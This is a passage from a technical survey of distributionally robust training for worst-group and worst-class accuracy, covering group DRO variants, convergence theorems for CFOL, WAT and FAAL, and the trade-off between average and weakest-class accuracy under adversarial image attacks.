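Abernethy and colleagues' objection about groups whose loss is high under every model applies to group DRO. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hospital patients whose medical tests are weak predictors of the outcome.

Konti and colleagues apply Agarwal and Zhang's remedy to groups of patients, minimising the worst group's excess loss (regret). To estimate the lowest loss the model could achieve on a group, they hold out part of the group's data, choose the best type of model by cross-validation on the rest, and measure its loss on the held-out part. They then subtract a margin for sampling error, because an estimate that is too high would understate how much the model could improve on that group.

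On medical data, they report up to 79% lower worst-group loss and up to 95% lower excess loss than earlier methods. Their model also has a new architecture that shares information between groups, so the gains don't come from the excess loss alone. The subtraction would have no effect on Waterbirds, because each group contains only one class.

### Shifts within a group

Like class weights, group weights don't protect against differences between a group's training and test images, which are a serious risk for a group with 56 training images. Those images might show only gulls in bamboo forests, while the test images show ducks under broadleaf trees.

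Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, address this with a second adversary, which brings back the min-max-max structure. It perturbs the network's internal representation of an image instead of the pixels. If $h(x)$ is the output of the second-to-last layer and $W$ is the last layer, training minimises

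$$\max_{q \in \Delta_m} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} \frac{q_g}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \; \max_{\|z - h(x_i)\| \le \epsilon_g} \ell(Wz, y_i).$$

The limit is $\epsilon_g = \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so small groups get larger perturbations. On Waterbirds, the limit for waterbirds on land would be 7.9 times the limit for landbirds on land. Moving the representations lets the adversary create examples that the training set lacks, whereas a KL or chi-squared ball within each group could only reweight the existing images.

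Jo and colleagues tested the method by changing which minority-group images went into the training set and which into the test set. They report that existing methods consistently failed under these shifts, while theirs performed well and also did better on the standard versions of the data.

Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, criticise two parts of this approach. Jo and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with a single gradient step, which may be far from the true worst case. Their formula for $\epsilon_g$ is also a rule of thumb, and the best limits may differ between groups in a way it doesn't capture. Testing every combination of ten values for four groups would take 10,000 training runs.

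Shen and colleagues replace the inner maximum with a formula that needs no search. It is exact for two-class problems with standard losses and gives an upper bound for more classes. They also let the optimiser choose the perturbation limits, along with a parameter $\eta$ that controls how far the group weights can move from uniform. The adversary maximises

$$\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g - \frac{\eta}{2} \sum_{g=1}^{m} \left(q_g - \frac{1}{m}\right)^2.$$

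If no weight becomes negative, the solution is $q_g = 1/m + (L_g - \bar L)/\eta$. Losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 with $\eta = 2$ give weights of 0.15, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.50. If the differences between the losses were a tenth as large, the weights would move a tenth as far from 0.25. This is an advantage over a ball of fixed radius, where the adversary moves the weights just as far even when the losses differ negligibly.

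Shen and colleagues' training problem has two levels, each with its own adversary over groups. The lower level fits the last layer $W$ to the training data. The upper level sets $\eta$, the limits $\epsilon_g$ and the rest of the network to minimise the worst-group loss on validation data. They prove that this method generalises about as well as an exhaustive grid search. They also report significantly better worst-group predictions when the group proportions and the images within the groups shift together.

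But the upper level trains most of the network on the validation set, so that set is no longer independent evidence. A fair comparison would also train ordinary group DRO on those images.

### Group weights under differential privacy

Differentially private training can interfere with group weights. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the trained model. The standard method clips each example's gradient to a maximum length, then adds random noise to the sum. Giving each Waterbirds group a quarter of the total weight requires multiplying the gradient of each waterbird on land by $0.25 \times 4795/56 \approx 21$, but clipping may then shorten it to the same length as every other gradient, removing most of the extra weight.

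Cairney-Leeming and colleagues avoid the large factors by sampling from each group in proportion to its current weight. They call their algorithm adaptively sampled and clipped worst-case group optimisation (ASC). With equal weights, a batch of 100 Waterbirds images has 25 from each group, which is 45% of all the waterbirds on land but only 0.7% of the landbirds on land. Sampling an image more often reveals more about it, so ASC clips the gradients of heavily sampled groups more tightly to keep the privacy guarantee the same for every image. It also adds noise to the group losses before using them to update the group weights.

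They compared ASC with a private version of loss reweighting and with a 2024 algorithm by Zhou and Bassily, whose original form assumes groups of equal size. They report that ASC has substantially higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods, with no loss of average accuracy. No algorithm of this kind can fully protect a tiny group, because over long training runs a group's maximum contribution to an update is roughly proportional to its size, however often the algorithm samples it. The privacy guarantee covers a person's features and label but not their group membership, which could matter if the groups are ethnicities or diagnoses.

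### When group labels are missing

Most data sets don't record attributes such as the background, and labelling every image is expensive. A small budget should go first to labelling the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, without group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

The simplest option for the training set is to sample the classes equally, which requires only class labels. In the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, this averaged 76.2% accuracy on the worst group over the four data sets. Just Train Twice (JTT), a more elaborate method, averaged 74.1%. JTT trains a network briefly, then repeats the examples that the network misclassified many times in a second training run, on the assumption that these mostly come from the minority groups.

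A developer with group labels for a few examples can use them to train a second network that predicts the attribute. Probabilistic group DRO (PG-DRO) then splits each unlabelled example between groups. If the second network gives a waterbird photograph an 80% probability of having a land background, 80% of its loss counts towards waterbirds on land and 20% towards waterbirds on water. Shen and colleagues train the two networks together so that the group predictions improve worst-group performance on the validation set, even if those predictions are inaccurate. The lipstick experiment also suggests that approximate groups can work.

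In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested harder conditions, with small data sets, very strong spurious correlations, and validation sets that had the same correlations as the training sets. They ran group DRO and the other methods that need group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis. It computes a map of the pixels that influenced each prediction, then clusters the maps to find different decision strategies.

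The automatic labels were often unreliable when the features were complex or the minority groups were tiny. It was also hard to choose settings because the validation sets had so few minority examples. Methods that used explanations of the network's predictions generally did better than group DRO and other methods that didn't. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds training images edited to break the shortcut, was the most consistent.

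The ranking deserves some caution because Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training, and because Bender helped develop counterfactual knowledge distillation. The difficulty with validation data is more likely than the ranking to apply to other work. Sagawa and colleagues gave Waterbirds a validation set with equal numbers of each bird on land and water, and warned that tuning would be noisier without it.

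## What the convergence proofs guarantee

The papers on CFOL, WAT and FAAL contain theorems as well as experiments. The theorems for CFOL and WAT rest on an argument from game theory that works fully only for convex losses. A loss is convex if averaging two parameter settings never gives a higher loss than the average of their two losses. Cross-entropy loss is convex for linear classifiers but not for neural networks, so the theorems guarantee much less than the convex theory does.

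### From low regret to a good model

Think of training as a game that lasts $T$ steps. At step $t$, one player picks the model $\theta^t$, the adversary picks the class distribution $q^t$, and the result is the weighted loss $\sum_y q_y^t L_y(\theta^t)$. Let $\varepsilon_\theta$ and $\varepsilon_q$ be the average regret per step of the model player and the adversary. Four steps then limit the worst-class loss of the averaged model $\bar\theta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \theta^t$:

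1. By convexity, the loss of $\bar\theta$ on each class is at most the average loss of $\theta^1, \dots, \theta^T$ on that class.
2. Because the adversary has low regret, no class has an average loss more than $\varepsilon_q$ above the average result of the game.
3. Because the model player has low regret, the average result of the game is at most $\varepsilon_\theta$ above what the best single model would have scored against the same class distributions.
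4. That score is no higher than the smallest worst-class loss any model can reach, since a weighted average of class losses never exceeds the largest.

Together they give

$$\max_y L_y(\bar\theta) \;\le\; \min_\theta \max_y L_y(\theta) + \varepsilon_\theta + \varepsilon_q.$$

If the average regrets are 0.01 and 0.02, the averaged model's worst-class loss is within 0.03 of the best possible. The argument still holds when an attacker perturbs the inputs, because the maximum of convex functions is convex.

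The last model of a training run may be much worse than the average of the run's models. Suppose $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1, and the losses on two classes are $\theta$ and $1-\theta$. The best choice is 0.5. When class 1 has more weight, the model moves towards 0, which raises the loss on class 2, and the adversary then shifts weight to class 2. $\theta$ can keep oscillating around 0.5 without settling there, while its average over the run approaches 0.5. Abernethy and colleagues point out that their theory requires the average, although developers normally keep the final model. Proofs for the final model exist only for special cases.

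### Rates for convex problems

Abernethy and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps, each on an example from the group with the highest loss, the averaged model's expected worst-group loss is at most $WL/\sqrt{T}$ above the optimum, plus a term for sampling error. Here $W$ is the greatest distance the parameters can move from their starting point and $L$ is the largest gradient. If $WL = 1$, 10,000 steps bring the first term down to 0.01. However, finding the worst group at every step takes a lot of computation, because it requires a pass over the comparison data of all groups.

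Their second algorithm makes more progress per pass. In each pass, it updates exponential weights over the groups, then takes a gradient step on all the training data. After $T$ passes, its excess training loss is at most $2WL\sqrt{\log g}/T$ for $g$ groups. With four groups and $WL = 1$, this bound falls below 0.01 after 236 passes.

*Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that requires only one example per step. It draws a group from the adversary's current distribution, then an example from that group, and uses the example to update both the model and the distribution. The adversary follows Exp3-IX, a variant of Exp3 that adds a small constant to the sampling probability before dividing by it. This biases the estimates slightly but limits their size. CFOL limits their size by mixing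 in the uniform distribution.

They also correct an error in earlier proofs. The model trains on whichever groups the adversary picks, so the adversary's past choices affect its future payoffs. A proof that compares the players only with alternatives fixed in advance doesn't account for this, because the best alternative depends on how the game went.

The table shows how many examples each algorithm needs to get within $\epsilon$ of the optimum for $m$ groups, leaving out constants:

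| Algorithm | Examples per step | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| One example from every group | $m$ | $m \log m/\epsilon^2$ |
| Exp3-IX adversary | 1 | $m \log m/\epsilon^2$ |
| Group DRO | 1 | $m^2 \log m/\epsilon^2$ |

Any algorithm needs at least on the order of $m/\epsilon^2$, so the first two are close to optimal. Group DRO's extra factor of $m$ comes from drawing groups uniformly and then multiplying by $m$, which makes the gradients up to $m$ times as large. CFOL's reweighted variant does the same with classes. These are upper bounds, and group DRO may do better in practice, but they give a theoretical reason to sample from the learned distribution instead of reweighting.

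### What is left without convexity

Suppose training alternates between two networks, one with losses of 0 and 1 on two classes and the other with losses of 1 and 0. Each has a worst-class loss of 1. Choosing between them with equal probability for each image gives an expected loss of 0.5 on both classes. If the loss were convex in the parameters, a single model with the averaged parameters would do at least as well as the random choice.

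Averaging the parameters of two neural networks can produce a network whose output is unrelated to that of either one. Suppose a network with two hidden units outputs $a_1 \max(0, w_1 x) + a_2 \max(0, w_2 x)$. With $a_1 = w_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = w_2 = -1$, the output is $x$. Swapping the two units leaves the output unchanged. But averaging the original parameters with the swapped ones sets all four to zero, so the output is zero for every $x$.

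So the first step of the argument fails for neural networks. The third fails too, because gradient descent has no general regret guarantee on non-convex losses. The second step still holds, because Hedge and Exp3 need losses to be within a known range but not convex, so the adversary's regret stays low whatever kind of model is being trained. Zhang, Bai and colleagues' theorem bounds the adversary's expected average regret below 0.01 for Exp3-IX with ten classes and ten million draws.

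The step that still holds bounds each class's loss averaged over all the networks in the run. The bound applies if a developer draws one of those networks at random for every prediction, provided that any attacker chooses the class before the draw. A majority vote avoids the randomness, but its error can be up to twice the networks' average error, because the vote fails only if at least half of them are wrong. More importantly, this step does not compare the result with the best achievable worst-class loss, and the bound is high if the networks do badly on the adversary's distribution throughout training.

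### CFOL's theorem

Pethick and colleagues prove a result of this kind for CFOL. Draw $n$ networks at random from a run of $T$ sampled images. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\max_y \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \hat L_y(\theta^{t_j}) \le \frac{6C}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{4k\log(2k/\delta)}{T}} + \frac{(1+2k)\log(2k/\delta)}{3T} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2k/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2\log(2k/\delta)}{3n}.$$

The theorem assumes that each loss lies between 0 and 1 and that the total loss on the sampled images stays below $C$, whatever sequence of classes and images the network sees.

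Some models meet this assumption with a fixed $C$. The perceptron, a simple linear classifier, makes a limited number of mistakes on cleanly separable data, however long it trains, so the first term shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. Pethick and colleagues use the linear case to explain the benefit of focusing on classes. To fit all $N$ examples, ordinary training needs on the order of $CN$ steps and FOL needs about $C + N$. CFOL needs about $C + k$ steps to reduce the loss on the worst class.

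A network under attack keeps making mistakes, so $C$ grows with $T$, and Pethick and colleagues say it is usually some fraction of $T$. Because an error rate can't exceed 1, the theorem's bound is informative only if the mean error on sampled images is below 1/6. Pethick and colleagues put the average error in adversarial training at "almost 1/2" even on CIFAR-10, the easiest of their main data sets. At an error of 1/2, the first term of the bound alone is 3.

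Part of the problem is that the proof ends by rounding $2C + 4\sqrt{kC\log k}$ up to $6C$. With ten classes, ten million images and an error of one half, the unrounded version gives a bound of 1.004 instead of 3. Its leading term, $2C/T$, is below 1 only when the mean sampled error is below one half, so the unrounded bound still doesn't help at the error rates of adversarial training.

The remaining factor of 2 is also avoidable. CFOL draws half its images from the learned distribution $q$ and half uniformly, and the proof covers the case where every error is on an image from $q$. Suppose the mean error is 0.6 on images from $q$ and 0.5 on the others, or 0.55 overall. The printed first term is then 3.3, and the unrounded version is 1.10. Applying the adversary's regret bound directly to the images from $q$ limits every class's average error to about 0.605, apart from random variation in the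 sampling. A developer can record the error on images from $q$ during training and get a meaningful bound without assuming anything about $C$.

The bound also depends on the step size, and the figure of 0.605 uses the theoretical value. The experiments use a much smaller $\eta = 2 \times 10^{-6}$. If each image counts as one update, the regret term $\log k/(\eta T)$ is then about 0.115, which raises the bound to about 0.72.

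None of these calculations applies when only one network is used. For ten classes and $\delta = 0.05$, the sum of the two terms that contain $n$ is 7.5 for one network, first falls below 1 at 20 networks, and reaches 0.1 at about 1,300. Pethick and colleagues argue that a small ensemble is enough because the errors are so large, and that one network suffices in practice. Only their experiments, not the theorem, support using one network. The random draw also includes networks from the first few epochs, which no developer would deploy.

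The bounded-loss requirement doesn't rule out training the network on cross-entropy, because CFOL's scores use the zero-one loss and the theorem allows any training rule that keeps the number of mistakes below $C$. The theorem doesn't establish whether gradient descent on cross-entropy is such a rule. Its guarantee also applies only to the training images and the attack used in training.

### WAT's theorem

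Li and Liu prove that over $T$ epochs

$$\max_y \min_t L_y^{\text{val}}(\theta^t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{y=0}^{k} q_y^t L_y^{\text{val}}(\theta^t) + \frac{\log(k+1)}{\eta T}.$$

The left side takes the minimum over epochs for each class before taking the maximum over classes, so different classes can use different networks. If training alternates between the two networks with losses (0, 1) and (1, 0), each class has a lowest loss of 0, so the left side is 0 even though every network in the run has a worst-class loss of 1.

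The theorem doesn't refer to any single classifier, although Li and Liu describe it as a bound on the worst-class cost of the best classifier. It limits the final network's loss on only one class, because their printed rule for choosing that network is flawed, and it doesn't cover the corrected rule.

The standard regret bound for Hedge puts an upper limit on $(1-\eta)$ times each class's average loss over the run. Li and Liu assume that each class's average loss is at least $1/(1-\eta)$ times its lowest loss, so that they can replace the average with the minimum. Keeping the average would be more useful, because it would need no such assumption and would give a guarantee for a random choice among the networks from the different epochs.

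Updating only once per epoch makes the regret term large. It is 0.24 with ten classes, $\eta = 0.1$ and 100 epochs. The theorem also assumes that the held-out losses lie between 0 and 1, but the TRADES loss that WAT uses can exceed 1. A network that gives ten classes equal probabilities has a cross-entropy of 2.3, so the assumption probably fails at the start of training.

### FAAL's theorem

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed FAAL, compare its weighted loss $L_{\text{FAAL}}$ with the ordinary average loss $L$. Their theorem states that

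$$\Pr(L_{\text{FAAL}} > L) \ge 1 - e^{-\tau n + O(n)},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples. The term $O(n)$ stands for anything that grows at most in proportion to $n$, so it could cancel $-\tau n$. If it were $0.6n$ and $\tau$ were 0.5, the right side would be $1 - e^{0.1n}$, which is negative. The supplement has the same $O(n)$ in the theorem, the lemma behind it and the proof. It is probably a misprint for $o(n)$, a term that grows more slowly than $n$ and so can't cancel $-\tau n$ in large samples.

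Correcting the exponent wouldn't make the theorem informative, because its main inequality doesn't depend on probability. FAAL's adversary picks the worst distribution in a ball around uniform weights. The ball includes the uniform weights, so $L_{\text{FAAL}}$ is never below $L$ for the same class losses. The two are equal when every class has the same loss, so the theorem's strict inequality is false in that case.

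The same reasoning covers a shift in the class mix at test time if the new mix lies in the ball and the loss within each class stays the same. Zhang and colleagues' proof uses a lemma about the empirical distribution of $n$ random samples, then replaces that distribution with the uniform one, which involves no sampling.

An upper bound on the average loss is also of little use for the worst class. The size of the ball gives a better guarantee. With ten classes and $\tau = 0.5$, the ball as printed includes a distribution that gives the worst class a weight of about 0.57. If losses can't be negative, the worst-class loss is therefore at most about 1.75 times $L_{\text{FAAL}}$. Neither this bound nor the theorem establishes that training makes $L_{\text{FAAL}}$ small.

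### From training images to new ones

Li and Liu's second theorem concerns generalisation. For a loss between 0 and 1 and classes of equal size, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model's true worst-class risk is at most its worst-class risk on the sample plus

$$2\max_y \mathfrak{R}_y + 3\sqrt{\frac{k\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Since $N/k$ is the number of examples per class, the second term depends on the size of each class rather than the size of the data set. For $\delta = 0.05$, it is 0.06 with CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images per class and 0.18 with CIFAR-100's 500, although both data sets have 50,000 training images. The true values are probably higher, because the bound has to hold for all classes at once. That would normally replace $\log(2/\delta)$ with $\log(2k/\delta)$ and raise the two figures to 0.07 and 0.27.

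The first term is the larger obstacle. $\mathfrak{R}_y$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available models can match random noise on the examples of class $y$. If the network is flexible enough to produce any pattern of right and wrong answers on those examples, the complexity is 1/2, the first term is 1, and the bound holds trivially. Li and Liu then study linear classifiers, which are much less flexible.

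Abernethy and colleagues give a similar bound for groups, in which the error shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size. On Waterbirds, the smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land, so its size would determine the error bound for the whole problem, even though there are 3,498 landbirds on land.

Larger groups can have better guarantees than this. Zhang, Bai and colleagues give each group its own rate by multiplying its risk by a scale factor and drawing larger batches from larger groups. For convex problems, the excess risk of group $i$ then shrinks in proportion to $(1/n_{\min} + 1/\sqrt{n_i})\log m$, where $n_i$ is the group's size and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. Ignoring the logarithm and constants, this is 0.035 for the largest Waterbirds group, compared with 0.134 if the smallest group's rate applied to every group. The guarantee for the smallest group,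 waterbirds on land, would improve only with more images of that group.

### Non-convex results from 2025 and 2026

Most proofs for non-convex games show only that training reaches a nearly stationary point, where neither player can improve much by taking a small step. Khan and Xu (2026) give some of the strongest such results in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*. Their algorithm needs on the order of $\sqrt{N}/\epsilon^4$ gradient evaluations when the loss on $N$ training examples is smooth and the adversary's objective is concave, as it is for class weights. Here $\epsilon$ measures the distance from stationarity. Reducing $\epsilon$ tenfold takes 10,000 times as many evaluations, whereas the same reduction in the convex group problem takes 100 times as many examples. In their comparison, a 2025 algorithm by Jiang and colleagues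 has the same rate but requires concavity, and a 2025 algorithm by Lin and colleagues needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^8$ evaluations.

Khan and Xu replace concavity with a weaker condition, the extended Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, which requires the adversary's gradient to be larger the further its payoff is from the maximum. This rules out points where the adversary gets stuck below its maximum. The weaker condition matters for the full min-max-max problem because choosing the attacker's pixels is not a concave problem. But PGD can get stuck on a real network, and Khan and Xu don't prove that adversarially trained networks satisfy the condition.

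Even an exactly stationary point can be useless. One example is a ten-class network whose weights and biases are all zero and whose activations are smooth and output zero for an input of zero. It gives each class a probability of 0.1 for every image, attacked or not, so its accuracy is no better than guessing. If the class weights are also equal, this point is exactly stationary, because the network's gradient is zero and the adversary gains nothing by changing the class weights.

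Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, prove something stronger for a much smaller model. Their model is a single neuron that predicts $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is a function such as $\max(0, t)$, and training minimises the worst group's squared error. The problem is non-convex, and some of the labels may be arbitrarily wrong. If $w_*$ is the best neuron and $\text{OPT}$ is its loss on its worst group, the algorithm finds a $\hat w$ with

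$$\|\hat w - w_*\|_2^2 \le C\,\text{OPT} + \epsilon$$

with high probability, for a constant $C > 1$ that doesn't depend on the number of groups or inputs. A neuron close to $w_*$ makes similar predictions, so its loss on every group is also within a constant factor of $\text{OPT}$, plus a multiple of $\epsilon$. This compares the result with the best possible model, as the convex theory does. The number of examples required also matches the best rate for convex group problems, up to logarithmic factors.

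The guarantee holds only if, in every group, the inputs don't have heavy tails and the examples that activate the neuron are varied enough. It doesn't cover attacks, classification or networks with more than one neuron. The constant $C$ also weakens the guarantee when the best neuron already does badly on some group. Cao and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm can bring the constant down to 1, even with a single group.

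## Choosing how much average accuracy to give up

Raising the accuracy of the weakest class usually lowers the accuracy of others, and a convergence proof can't establish how large a drop is acceptable. Each method has a setting that controls this trade-off, such as CFOL's mixing parameter, WAT's step size or FAAL's radius. The right value depends on which classes will appear in use, how much harm each error does and whether an attacker can choose the class.

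### Why the first gains are cheap

The two-class theory of Xu, Dan and colleagues also shows why average accuracy falls. In their theory, doubling the weight of class 0 raises the threshold for predicting class 1 from 1/2 to 2/3. Suppose 100 inputs each have a 60% probability of belonging to class 1. With equal weights, the classifier labels them all as class 1 and gets about 60 right. With the doubled weight, it labels them all as class 0 and gets about 40 right, because it gains the roughly 40 inputs in class 0 but loses the roughly 60 in class 1.

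For inputs with a 51% probability of being class 1, the same switch gains 49 correct predictions and loses 51, a net loss of only 2 per 100 inputs. Each further increase in the weight switches inputs that are more clearly class 1, so the classifier loses more correct predictions on class 1 for each one it gains on class 0.

In the two-class model of Xu, Liu and colleagues, with the values used earlier, the boundary with the lowest average error under attack has an error of 4.68% on the wide class and 3.06% on the compact one. The average is 3.87%. Moving the boundary until both classes have the same error gives 3.94% on each, so the worst-class error falls by 0.74 points and the average rises by only 0.07. The first half of the move raises the average error by about 0.02 points and the second half by about 0.05, although both halves reduce the error on the wide class by about the same amount.

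Real data sets have more classes, and several can be weak at once. Zhi and colleagues found that the class accuracies of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 formed one cluster near 60% and a smaller one near 23%. If training improves only the weakest class, another class in the lower cluster soon becomes the weakest, so the method has to improve the whole cluster at the expense of the stronger classes.

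### When the average need not fall

Reweighting cannot improve the average error of a classifier if that error is already as low as possible, but trained networks rarely reach that minimum. Training minimises cross-entropy on a limited set of images, so a different weighting can lower the network's average error on new images.

On STL10, CFOL more than doubled robust accuracy on the weakest class compared with average training with attacks, and it raised average robust accuracy from 36.9% to 37.6%. The gain in the average could be chance, since each average has a standard error of about 0.5 points. The two other alternatives that Pethick and colleagues tested, LCVaR and FOL, also had higher averages than the baseline, at 38.6% and 37.4%, so the baseline run may have been a little unlucky. CFOL's average accuracy on clean images was 2 points lower. The result is good evidence that the weakest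 class can improve without a noticeable loss of average robustness, but weak evidence that CFOL improves the average.

The amount of average accuracy lost also depends on the method's target. Benz and colleagues raise a class's weight when its held-out accuracy is below the average and lower it when its accuracy is above. (Their text describes this rule, but the printed update has the wrong sign and would do the reverse.) The size of the difference doesn't matter, so a class slightly above the average loses weight as fast as one far above it. With their step size of 0.001, a class that stays below the average for 1,000 updates ends up with about 7.4 times the weight of one that stays above it.

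This method pushes the classes towards equal accuracy but lowers the average. With a ResNet56, robust accuracy on the weakest class rose from 16.3% to 27.0%, but the average fell from 47.8% to 39.2%. With a Wide ResNet-28-10, the weakest class gained 3.4 points and the average lost 9.5. In ordinary training without attacks, the same Wide ResNet lost 2.5 points of average accuracy while its weakest class stayed at 89.0%, so the classes became more equal only because the better ones got worse.

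Benz and colleagues conclude that accuracy, robustness and fairness form a "triangular trade-off". Their results show that making classes more equal can lower average accuracy. But CFOL achieved a similar gain on the weakest class, about 10 points over three runs, while losing 1.5 points of average robust accuracy. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but the difference in average accuracy lost is large enough to suggest that much of the loss in Benz and colleagues' experiments came from their method.

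### The perturbation limit

The perturbation limit also affects the trade-off. Ma and colleagues found that training with a larger limit increases the differences in accuracy between classes. This makes sense if attacks bring the classes closer together, because classes that were already close would overlap first.

Pethick and colleagues' results with two limits fit this pattern. However, they used the same limit for training and testing, so their results can't separate the effect of the training limit from that of the testing limit.

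| Limit | Method | Clean average | Clean weakest class | Robust average | Robust weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Average training with attacks | 82.4% | 63.3% | 51.4% | 23.5% |
| 8/255 | CFOL | 83.1% | 68.3% | 50.1% | 32.0% |
| 12/255 | Average training with attacks | 75.1% | 38.5% | 40.5% | 9.3% |
| 12/255 | CFOL | 75.9% | 57.3% | 38.7% | 17.0% |

With average training, raising the limit from 8/255 to 12/255 nearly doubled the gap between average and weakest-class accuracy on clean images, from 19 to 37 points. The robust gap grew only from 28 to 31 points, but the weakest class lost more than half of its robust accuracy. CFOL's robust gain for the weakest class fell from 8.5 to 7.7 points, while the loss in average accuracy rose from 1.2 to 1.8 points. A developer who doesn't expect attacks as large as 12/255 should therefore choose a smaller limit before using weights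 to improve the weakest class.

### A decision under AutoAttack

Pethick and colleagues measured the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks under AutoAttack. Adversarial training that minimizes the average loss gives 46.35% accuracy on average and 12.6% on the weakest class, while CFOL gives 44.40% and 20.7%. If the same class is weakest in both networks, choosing CFOL raises accuracy on that class by 8.1 points and lowers the mean accuracy of the other nine by about 3.1 points, from 50.1% to 47.0%.

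Let $s$ be the share of cases in use that belong to the weakest class, with the rest divided equally among the other nine. CFOL has the higher expected accuracy when $8.1s > 3.07(1-s)$, which means when $s$ is above about 27%. For $k$ classes, a gain of $G$ points on the weakest class and a loss of $A$ points on the average over equal classes, the break-even share is

$$s^* = \frac{kA + G}{k(A+G)}.$$

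If the average doesn't fall, the break-even share is $1/k$, or 10% for ten classes. If a different class is weakest under CFOL, CFOL must have raised the originally weakest class's accuracy above 20.7%, so the break-even share for that class is below 27%.

Few applications will have 27% of their cases in one of ten classes, so average training usually gives higher expected accuracy here. CFOL can still be better if some errors do more harm than others. If all classes are equally common, it is better when an error on the weakest class does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as an error on any other, as a missed stop sign easily could.

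The choice also changes if an attacker can pick the class. An attacker who always picks the weakest class succeeds in 87.4% of attempts against a classifier trained for average accuracy and 79.3% against one trained with CFOL, so CFOL is clearly better, though still poor. CFOL has the higher expected accuracy once about 19% of attacks target the weakest class, if the rest target random images.

Many of the inputs a deployed classifier receives won't be attacked. On clean inputs, average training with attacks and CFOL had almost the same average accuracy over three runs (83.2% and 83.1%), but CFOL's accuracy on its weakest class was much higher, at 68.4% compared with 57.5%. The case for CFOL is therefore stronger if attacks are rare.

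The break-even share also depends on the data. On Imagenette, CFOL raised the weakest class's accuracy under AutoAttack from 22.5% to 31.9% and lowered the average from 59.1% to 58.4%. Assuming equal class sizes, the break-even share is about 17%.

### CFOL's mixing parameter

This calculation suggests how to choose CFOL's mixing parameter $\gamma$. CFOL minimizes $\gamma$ times the average loss plus $1-\gamma$ times the largest class loss, which is the expected loss when a share $1-\gamma$ of attackers target the weakest class and the others attack random images. A developer who expects a tenth of attackers to target the weakest class could therefore start with $\gamma = 0.9$, and one who expects half could start with $\gamma = 0.5$.

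For a system without attackers, $\gamma$ describes how far the class mix could shift. With ten classes, $\gamma = 0.9$ covers every mix in which each class makes up between 9% and 19% of cases. The upper limit rises to 37% for $\gamma = 0.7$ and 55% for $\gamma = 0.5$. If the developer already knows the mix, fixed weights equal to the known shares give the right objective without an adversary.

Pethick and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 networks at each setting. The table shows means and standard deviations under a 20-step PGD attack. The last column gives the break-even share for moving from the row above to the current one.

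| Setting | Average | 20% tail | Weakest class | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training with attacks | 51.6 ± 0.3% | 25.4 ± 4.3% | 20.7 ± 2.5% | |
| CFOL, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 51.1 ± 0.2% | 28.8 ± 2.8% | 27.2 ± 3.3% | 16% |
| CFOL, $\gamma = 0.7$ | 50.9 ± 0.4% | 30.8 ± 2.2% | 29.7 ± 1.4% | 16% |
| CFOL, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 50.1 ± 0.1% | 33.9 ± 4.0% | 30.8 ± 5.2% | 46% |

As the theory predicts, the first step lowers average accuracy only slightly. A mixing parameter of 0.9 raises accuracy on the weakest class by 6.5 points and lowers the average by half a point. Going from 0.7 to 0.5 lowers the average by another 0.8 points and raises the weakest class by 1.2, far less than the variation between runs. The rise in the tail is also within that variation. On these results, 0.7 is a better default than the 0.5 that Pethick and colleagues use in most of their experiments, unless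 the developer expects most attackers to choose the class.

### WAT's step size

WAT has no strong floor on its class weights, so its step size $\eta$ largely determines how uneven they become. Suppose the weights start equal and one class's held-out loss stays 0.5 above the others' for ten epochs. That class ends up with 1.05 times the weight of each other class for $\eta = 0.01$, 1.65 times for $\eta = 0.1$ and 12 times for $\eta = 0.5$.

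Li and Liu report these results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the break-even share again compares each row with the one above:

| Setting | Clean average | Clean weakest class | AutoAttack average | AutoAttack weakest class | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.1% | 64.6% | 48.6% | 21.7% | |
| WAT, $\eta = 0.01$ | 81.5% | 68.0% | 47.7% | 22.6% | 57% |
| WAT, $\eta = 0.05$ | 81.8% | 69.3% | 47.1% | 28.1% | 19% |
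| WAT, $\eta = 0.1$ | 81.0% | 69.5% | 46.0% | 30.1% | 40% |
| WAT, $\eta = 0.5$ | 79.3% | 67.3% | 44.0% | 31.1% | 71% |

The smallest step size hardly helps the weakest class under attack, probably because the weights stay too close to equal. A step size of 0.05 gives the best trade-off, gaining 6.4 points over TRADES on the weakest class while losing 1.6 points of average accuracy. The largest step size is hard to justify. Compared with 0.1, it gains 1 point on the weakest class under AutoAttack but loses 2.1 points on average, and it does worse on both clean measures. Under the CW attack, accuracy on the weakest class falls from 33.3% to 32.5%.

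Li and Liu don't report how much the results in this table vary between runs, so the break-even shares are rough. The steady fall in the AutoAttack average is more reliable than the exact gain at each step.

### FAAL's radius

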